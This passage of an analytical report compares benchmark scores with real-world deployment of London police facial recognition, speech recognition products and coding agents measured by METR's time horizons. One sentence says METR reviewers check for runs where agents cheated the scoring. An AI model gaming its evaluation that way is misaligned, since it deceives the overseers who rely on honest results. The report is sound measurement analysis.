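The force has also said that its results beat NPL's prediction of one false alert per 6,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. At that rate, three million faces would have produced 500 false alerts instead of ten. But the prediction was for a cut-off of 0.60, and the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a cut-off of 0.64 for deployments in January 2026, with about 16,800 photographs on the watchlist. If the force used similar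 settings the year before, NPL's results implied fewer than about 200 false alerts, which is consistent with ten.

Police cannot count the wanted people their cameras miss. At a cut-off of 0.64, the system failed to recognize NPL's volunteers on 21 percent of walks. If the miss rate on the street was similar, the cameras that produced 2,067 correct alerts also missed people on the watchlist about 550 times. The count of false alerts may also be slightly low, because the force's records count some unconfirmed alerts as correct.

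Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on who was in the crowds. If half the people scanned were Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten involving Black people would be about 5 percent. If 40 percent were Black, it would be about 1 percent. Black people make up roughly 14 percent of London's population, although the share is higher in some of the places where police use the cameras. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from the make-up of the watchlist as well as from the algorithm.

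### Whether laboratory scores mislead

Domain shift is one reason for the gap that Raji and Fried noted between test scores and field trials. It occurs when the images that software processes in use differ in kind from those it was trained or tested on. Stanford HAI's *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) grew out of a workshop where computer scientists, lawyers and industry representatives largely agreed that performance in new settings was very uncertain. The paper calls for tests of operational accuracy and says that academic laboratories cannot do this alone.

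Canmetin and colleagues object that the photographs in benchmarks such as NIST's are too clean, the galleries are too small, and the people in them are unrepresentative.

NPL's results strongly support the complaint about clean photographs. NPL also searched for its volunteers using about 4,000 still pictures, including selfies and phone snapshots. The software ranked the right person first every time, and only 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653. A cut-off of 0.64 would therefore have missed at most about 0.3 percent of the still pictures, but it missed 21 percent of the walks past a street camera. Both tests used the same algorithm, volunteers and watchlist photographs. Some of the gap comes from faces that the camera never captured properly, which better matching software could not fix.

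The objection about gallery size matters for searches of hundreds of millions of internet photographs, but much less for British street cameras, because their watchlists are far smaller than NIST's gallery of 12 million. On representativeness, Canmetin and colleagues point out that NPL's test had too few teenagers and no children under 12, although police cameras scan both groups.

Operational testing has improved since the first London trials. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used real streets, real cameras and a range of cut-offs. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent test and the substantial gain in accuracy in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023), but still asked for more oversight. NPL (2026) has since tested a second product, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the 2022 dataset. Reusing the footage lets police compare products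 on the same scale, as NIST's mugshot tests do. The footage cannot show how either product performs in rain or winter darkness, because all five days were bright and sunny.

NEC's miss rate in NIST's strict laboratory searches fell sharply in 2018, and its system performed much better on the street in 2022 than in the earlier London trials. A reader of NIST's reports could reasonably have expected live recognition to improve, but could not have predicted that it would miss one person in five at a cut-off strict enough to make false alerts rare.

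### The expansion from 2024 to 2026

Most of London's arrests from live facial recognition date from 2024 or later. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use of facial recognition* reports more than 1,300 between January 2024 and September 2025. The Metropolitan Police put the overall total at just over 1,400 in October 2025. The total had passed 2,100 by April 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

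Other forces have followed, and thirteen had used the technology by the end of 2025, according to techUK. On one December day in Manchester, cameras scanned about 40,800 faces and raised 15 alerts, which led to one arrest, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales.

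Police are also moving from vans to fixed cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras mounted on street furniture, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, but without a comparison area this is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026.

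If software is usable when it produces only a handful of false alerts on a busy day, this software became usable between February 2020, when it produced seven false alerts from only 8,600 faces, and July 2022, when NPL began filming. NPL's results became public in spring 2023, and London's arrests rose quickly from 2024, so the lead time was about one to two years. Nobody had set a threshold in advance, so this one comes from hindsight. London's police had also been trying the technology since 2016, and the Bridges judgment and the pandemic probably delayed adoption.

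### British and European rules

In February 2024 police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court, arguing that it gave officers too much discretion. The High Court ruled in April 2026 that the policy was lawful, because it set the limits on watchlists and locations that had been missing in Bridges.

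The ruling had little to do with accuracy. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they were irrelevant to the legal question. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

The government consulted on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans in November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. Police would be allowed to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

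These plans do not specify how accurate a system must be. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes them in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks who will judge whether a particular application works well enough to use. As of November 17, the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not yet gone before Parliament.

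The European Union is much stricter. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

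A routine British deployment at a crime hotspot, with thousands of people on the watchlist, would be hard to fit within these exceptions. Better test scores would not change that, because the prohibition applies however accurate the software is. The prohibition does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates separately. Crow's Nest reported that in October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

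## Speech recognition tests and the arrival of voice products

Speech recognition is a useful check on the lessons from face recognition. NIST tested it for about two decades, neural networks transformed it, and millions of people now use it, but most of the early users were consumers rather than police or border agencies. Voice assistants reached consumers years before any system matched human transcribers on ordinary conversation. Automatic note-taking in clinics spread years after systems reached that level.

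### Counting errors in a transcript

The standard score is the word error rate. An evaluator lines up the software's transcript with a careful human one and counts the words it replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). If the human transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N.

Suppose a doctor says "do not take the blue pills before dinner" and the software writes "do take the blue bills before the dinner". The software dropped "not", changed "pills" to "bills" and added "the". Three errors in eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5 percent. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

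Speech recognition tests have no cut-off to choose, so a single error rate is more informative than it is for face recognition. But the word error rate counts every word equally, so dropping "not" from a doctor's instruction, which reverses its meaning, counts as much as adding a harmless "the".

### From read sentences to meetings

NIST began working with speech researchers in the mid-1980s, and its chart of results starts in 1988. These tests were looser than the face tests. NIST sent out recordings, and developers ran their own software on them (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*). In 2000, BBN and AT&T sent in corrected runs after the first results of that year's telephone test came out (NIST release notes, 2000).

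The early tasks were much easier than conversation. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the best results of the time.

| Material | Best software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of spoken digits (share of strings with an error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Read queries to a naval database, 1,000-word vocabulary | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news read into a good headset microphone | 6.6% | About 0.4% |
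| Telephone conversations between strangers | 43% | 4% |

Much of the difficulty came from the way people talk when they speak spontaneously. In one experiment Lippmann describes, volunteers held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The software got 52.6 percent of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8 percent in the reading.

As errors fell, NIST and the researchers moved to harder material. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news dropped from 16.2 to 13.5 percent in a year. In 2002 researchers began testing on meetings, partly because scores on broadcasts were getting too close to human ones. Near that level, Fiscus and colleagues explain, disagreements about what the speaker said make up a growing share of the measured errors, and a reliable test becomes expensive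 to prepare. Progress on meetings then stalled. With a microphone on each speaker's head, the best error rates in conference rooms were 25.9 percent in 2005, 24.2 percent in 2006 and 25.7 percent in 2007.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates for telephone conversation of 43 percent in 1995, 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004. The recordings changed between tests, so the trend is rough, but errors halved about every four years until 2000, then fell at a rate that would have taken nearly twelve years to halve them. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists no tests of telephone conversation after October 2004, and the last evaluation, in 2009, covered only meetings. The plateau of the late 2000s was therefore partly a real slowdown and partly a lack of measurement, much like the gap in NIST's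 mugshot searches after 2013.

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner, in *Rest in Peas*, declared conversational speech recognition dead. He argued that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, that more data and computing power no longer helped, and that the Pentagon's research agency had moved its funding elsewhere. He dated NIST's last conversational test to 2002 instead of 2004, but his reading of the trend was reasonable, though it soon proved wrong.

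### Deep learning and the claims of parity

According to Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, George Dahl joined the company's speech researchers as an intern in June 2010, when they had become interested in deep neural networks. Neural networks had been used for speech since the 1980s, but Gaussian mixtures, a statistical method for guessing which speech sound is in a short slice of audio, had worked better on large vocabularies. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, used a deep network for this instead and cut the error rate on telephone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent.

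A reader of headline scores could easily have missed this large advance, because 18.5 percent looks worse than the 15.2 percent of 2004. The older figure came from an elaborate competition system, whereas Seide and colleagues processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. The relevant comparison was between two methods in the same simple set-up. Microsoft soon put the new method into a service for indexing audio and video, where it reduced errors by a more modest 10 to 20 percent, according to Microsoft's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*. This happened before face search errors fell between 2013 and 2018, so someone who followed both fields had an early hint of that fall.

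By 2015 Saon and colleagues at IBM had reached an error rate of 8.0 percent on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations from NIST's 2000 test. Extrapolating from past trends, they expected software to match people on this task within a decade. The error rate had halved about every eight years since 1995, and at that pace it would have reached 4 percent, Lippmann's figure for people, in about 2023.

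Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its speech recognition software had matched human transcribers. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported word error rates of 5.8 percent for the software and 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. To get the human figure, they included the NIST recordings in a weekly batch of work for a commercial transcription firm, without telling the firm they were special. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the error rates were 11.0 percent for the software and 11.3 percent for the transcribers.

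IBM's researchers doubted the human figures, so Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three people to transcribe the calls and a fourth to check the work. The three transcribers took 12 to 14 times the length of the audio. The best of them had an error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's software came close on Switchboard, at 5.5 percent, but was far behind on CallHome, at 10.3 percent. That August, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reached 5.1 percent on Switchboard, and Microsoft acknowledged the stricter human figure in its announcement.

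The date of the crossing depends on which people the software had to match.

| Human error rate | How researchers measured it | When software matched it on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | Ordinary commercial transcription | October 2016 |
| 5.1% | Best of three careful transcribers, after a check | August 2017 |
| 4% | Older estimate from other Switchboard calls | Not by mid-2022, when the record was 4.3% |

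The 4.3 percent is from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), which also shows that some of the remaining error came from the test itself. Correcting the reference transcripts and changing the scoring rules lowered the record error rate to 2.3 percent. The same corrections would presumably lower the human error rates too.

None of these figures supports a precise date. Microsoft won in 2016 by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 of the test's 21,400 words. The companies ran their own systems on a public test that was 16 years old. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and that the software is very good at memorizing voices. They therefore reported scores on four other NIST sets that researchers had not used for more than ten years.

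According to *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), recognizers still worked only "for some people, most of the time". In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues tested commercial systems on real-life conversations and found error rates well above the lowest published rates.

### Voice products beside the scores

| Product | Launch | Best score then published for telephone conversation |
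|---|---|---|
| Google voice search on the iPhone | November 2008 | About 15% |
| Automatic captions on YouTube | November 2009 | About 15% |
| Siri on the iPhone | October 2011 | About 15% |
| Amazon's Alexa | November 2014 | 10.4% |
| Note-taking software across Kaiser Permanente, a US health system | August 2024 | 4.3% |

Lippmann reported in 1997 that many researchers expected speech recognition to become commonplace only when it approached human performance in everyday conditions. They made this prediction before the products existed, and it was wrong. Siri arrived five years before Microsoft claimed human parity, and Alexa arrived almost two years before.

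Commands are much easier to recognize than conversation because the software has fewer plausible words to choose from. In the naval database task, software that treated all 1,000 words as equally likely at every point got 17 percent of the words spoken wrong. Limiting it to words that could follow the previous one left about 60 real alternatives at each step and cut the error rate to 3.6 percent. If errors are independent, that raises the share of five-word commands recognized perfectly from 39 to 83 percent. A request to set an alarm or call a relative is less constrained than a naval query, but it is closer to one than to a chat between friends.

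A voice assistant can also be useful despite mistakes that would spoil a transcript. It can mishear the word "some" and still play the right song, and if it plays the wrong one, the user notices and tries again. Fortner himself noted in 2010 that saying "one" into a phone worked about as well as pressing the button. Dictation had spread early for similar reasons. Dragon's NaturallySpeaking went on sale in 1997, and its users wore headsets, spoke clearly and corrected the text as they went.

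Alexa is harder to explain from the scores because it listens from across a room. In NIST's 2007 meeting test, one team's error rate was 25.7 percent with head microphones, 40.6 percent with several microphones on the table and 46.7 percent with only one. People talking over one another caused part of the difference. A reader could have inferred that a home speaker would need several microphones (Amazon's had seven), but not that it would work well enough to sell.

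The threshold for releasing automatic captions was very low at first, because most online videos had no captions at all. According to Built In, the captions' mistakes were bad enough to inspire a parody series called *Caption Fail*.

Medical note-taking is the opposite case. Doctors had dictated notes to software for years, but the newer tools listen to the whole consultation and draft the note. At an error rate of 5 percent, the transcript of a 1,500-word consultation contains 75 mistakes, and even a correct transcript still has to be turned into a medical note. The tools spread once large language models could turn a rambling conversation into a usable summary for the doctor to check. Microsoft launched Dragon Copilot in March 2025, and that August Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records, announced its own tool for 2026. Kaiser's rollout came seven to eight years after the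 parity claims, and no one could have predicted from transcription scores when language models capable of writing the summaries would arrive.

### Error rates for Black and white speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and sex and the clip's length.

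The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Every system had a similar gap. Microsoft's did best, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's did worst, at 45 and 23 percent. Even for white speakers, the error rate of Microsoft's product was about three times that of its research system on Switchboard in 2017. The recordings and systems were different, but the product's error rate is closer to what buyers get.

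The average error rate for Black speakers was less than twice that for white speakers, but this understates the practical gap. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, 23 percent of the clips from Black speakers produced useless transcripts, 14 times the 1.6 percent for white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Their evidence points to the part of the software that interprets sound, which probably had too little Black speech in its training data. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Nearly all the words that Black speakers used were in the systems' vocabularies, and publicly available language models predicted their sentences slightly better than those of white speakers. Error rates were higher for people who used more features of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, New York, where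 interviewees used few of these features, the median error rate was 20 percent, close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted and that usage figures can hide it. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that errors made African American users feel that the technology was not made for them, and that these users changed how they spoke to get results. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four systems on conversations between home-care patients and nurses and found that all four were less accurate for Black patients.

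Newer software can also invent words that nobody said. In 2024 Koenecke and other researchers reported that OpenAI's Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the recordings they tested. Such rare errors barely change the word error rate, but one in a medical record could matter a great deal.

### Why recording drew more reaction than accuracy

No American city appears to have banned speech recognition because of its errors. When a voice assistant mishears, the person inconvenienced usually chose to use it and can see the mistake. Someone wrongly arrested after a face match did not choose to use the system and cannot see its error. The racial gap in speech recognition also became public as a product-quality problem, without an identifiable victim like Robert Williams.

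Recording affects people who never agreed to it, and existing privacy and wiretapping laws gave them grounds to complain. In 2019 news reports revealed that employees or contractors of Amazon, Google and Apple were listening to samples of users' recordings, and Apple suspended the practice that August. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long. Apple later agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri had recorded private conversations after switching on by accident. People have since made similar complaints about medical tools. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that it had recorded consultations without proper consent.

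Accuracy became a legal issue for people who depend on transcripts. The National Association of the Deaf sued Harvard and MIT in 2015 over online lectures with missing or unintelligible captions, and both universities later agreed to provide accurate ones. In June 2018, less than two years after Microsoft's parity claim, the Federal Communications Commission allowed captioned telephone services for people with hearing loss to rely on software alone. Unlike most of the consumer products, these services transcribe telephone conversations, the kind of speech used in the Switchboard test.

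## Software task tests and the spread of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and try again when something fails. The best-known measure of these agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reports the length of the tasks an agent can finish rather than an error rate, which makes its trend easy to quote in forecasts. The trend has correctly indicated fast progress, but it is a much weaker guide to how much work people can leave to an agent unattended.

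### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. In METR's original paper, they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

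An agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success depend on the ratio of t to h, so going from 10 to 20 minutes reduces them by the same proportion as going from 10 to 20 hours.

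For example, METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). An 80 percent chance of success means odds of four to one, so (25 ÷ 137)^k must equal one quarter, which makes k about 0.81. This value and the 50 percent horizon determine the rest of the curve.

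| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve predicts a 99 percent success rate on tasks about 30 seconds long. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The calculation still shows how much shorter tasks must be when a user needs high reliability.

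The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies widely from one task to another. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would all fail only one time in eight, but running GPT-5 three times would still leave at least a third of these tasks undone.

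### The trend up to early 2026

METR first reported in March 2025 that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks that take a person about two seconds. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates after enlarging its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and increasing the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

| Model and release date | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | Confidence interval |
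|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

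The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

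NIST avoided this sensitivity to the choice of tasks by rebuilding its 2013 mugshot test exactly. METR did run 14 models on the new tasks, which allows a direct comparison, but it acknowledges that the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

The difficulty of a task for an AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a human needs to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming a steady rise with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration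 since 2023 may be due to measuring difficulty in human time rather than to faster improvement in the models.

Other checks suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that reasonable alternatives for the shape of the fitted curve would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

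If the seven-month doubling trend had continued from early 2025, the best horizon would have grown from one hour to a little over three by February 2026. A four-month doubling time would have brought it to about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, reached about 12 hours. METR had first reported 14.5 hours and corrected a statistical mistake in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

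### Readings above 16 hours

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it had few left. It had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others.

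*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the replacement on November 20, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Metavert had projected week-long tasks for late 2026 from the earlier trend. The forecast was successful, but the comparison is loose because most of the new human times are estimates and the tasks have changed.

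The models did worse on tasks where software could not check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close with a rating of "borderline above the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast the models are improving on them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

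METR has also begun to rely on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged before release that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task of training a small language model as fast as possible, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. This judgment may well be sound, but it isn't a measurement that can be plotted on the same chart as GPT-2's results.

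### How these scores differ from NIST's

NIST publishes a result for everything developers submit, but METR chooses which models to test and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable ones. In mid-2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to choose the software that connects the model to its tools, repair broken tasks and review suspicious runs. A missing model can make it seem that a threshold was crossed later than it was, and readers can't tell whether this has happened.

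METR's tests are also less secret than NIST's. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out makes little difference to the time horizons of most models but cuts that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to about seven. NIST stops testing if the software an organisation submits tries to contact a server, whereas METR usually has to reach a commercial model through the developer's own servers.

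For deployment, the biggest difference is what the headline number means. NIST's strict setting of one false alarm in a thousand searches resembles the way some organisations run face recognition. Few organisations would run anything unattended that fails half the time. A 50 percent success rate can still be useful if someone checks the work:

expected time saved = p × T − c

Here p is the chance of success, T is the time the person would have taken, and c is the time spent instructing the agent and checking the result. On a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 saves time if instruction and checking together take less than about 68 minutes. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a failed attempt causes no other loss. If nobody checks, c includes only the time spent on instructions, but half of the tasks are left undone or done wrong. The usability threshold for coding agents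 therefore depends on how quickly a programmer can spot bad code, which METR's chart doesn't measure.

### Whether agents help experienced programmers

In a 2025 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR tested whether AI tools save developers time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent. But the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

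The developers mostly used models with time horizons of up to about an hour. A reader of METR's chart could overestimate how much such models would help them, because the horizons compare an agent with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, and these developers had worked on theirs for years. They needed much less time than a newcomer, and their projects had standards that an agent could not easily infer. The developers mistakenly thought that the tools were helping, which is a reason to be cautious about adoption surveys.

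METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026, the month covered by METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original group now appeared to be about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. AI use had become so widespread that many developers no longer wanted to work without it, so they withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most, which made its benefit harder to measure.

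A newer pilot avoids the problem by comparing one AI model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final performance in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence of recent progress on one task, but it does not show how much either model helps compared with using no model.

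Passing a test is also easier than writing code that a project will accept. METR asked maintainers, who decide what code an open-source project accepts, to review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a popular benchmark that scores code with automatic tests. The maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that had passed, citing code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, which human contributors normally can. Even so, a company that read a benchmark score of 70 percent as the share of usable code would have overestimated that share.

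Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar gap with current models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six of these models on its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

### How coding agents spread

Programmers were paying for AI help long before any model could finish an hour-long task. GitHub began selling Copilot, which suggests the next few lines of code, to the general public in June 2022, nine months before GPT-4 reached a horizon of about four minutes. As with early voice assistants, each task was small and users could see mistakes at once.

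Agents that carry out whole tasks came later. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and opened it to everyone in May. In Stack Overflow's survey of developers that summer, 52 percent said they did not use agents or kept to simpler AI tools. Anthropic said Claude Code's annualized revenue reached $1 billion by November 2025 and $2.5 billion by the following February.

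If an hour-long horizon was the point at which agents became usable, widespread deployment followed within nine months. But nobody had named that threshold beforehand, and the published scores came too late to help forecast Claude Code. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its chart in April 2025, when customers had been using Claude Code for more than five weeks. AI companies can sell a new ability on the day they announce it, without the wait for cameras or procurement rounds that delayed face recognition at airports, so forecasters could have predicted the product early enough to be useful only by extrapolating the trend.

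Use is heaviest inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in the autumn of 2026. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. This usage shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it is weak evidence that an outside company would find the same usage worth paying for, because OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices.

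### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's November report is valuable because it covers work that researchers actually gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23 percent without help in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

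These figures are far below what one would predict from METR's chart. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's would finish nearly nine in ten three-hour tasks. The models and tasks don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Real research tasks often come with vague instructions and depend on knowledge of earlier work, while METR designs its tasks to be self-contained. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

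In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compares real-world horizons at 80 percent success with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam puts the real-world horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, exceed 100.

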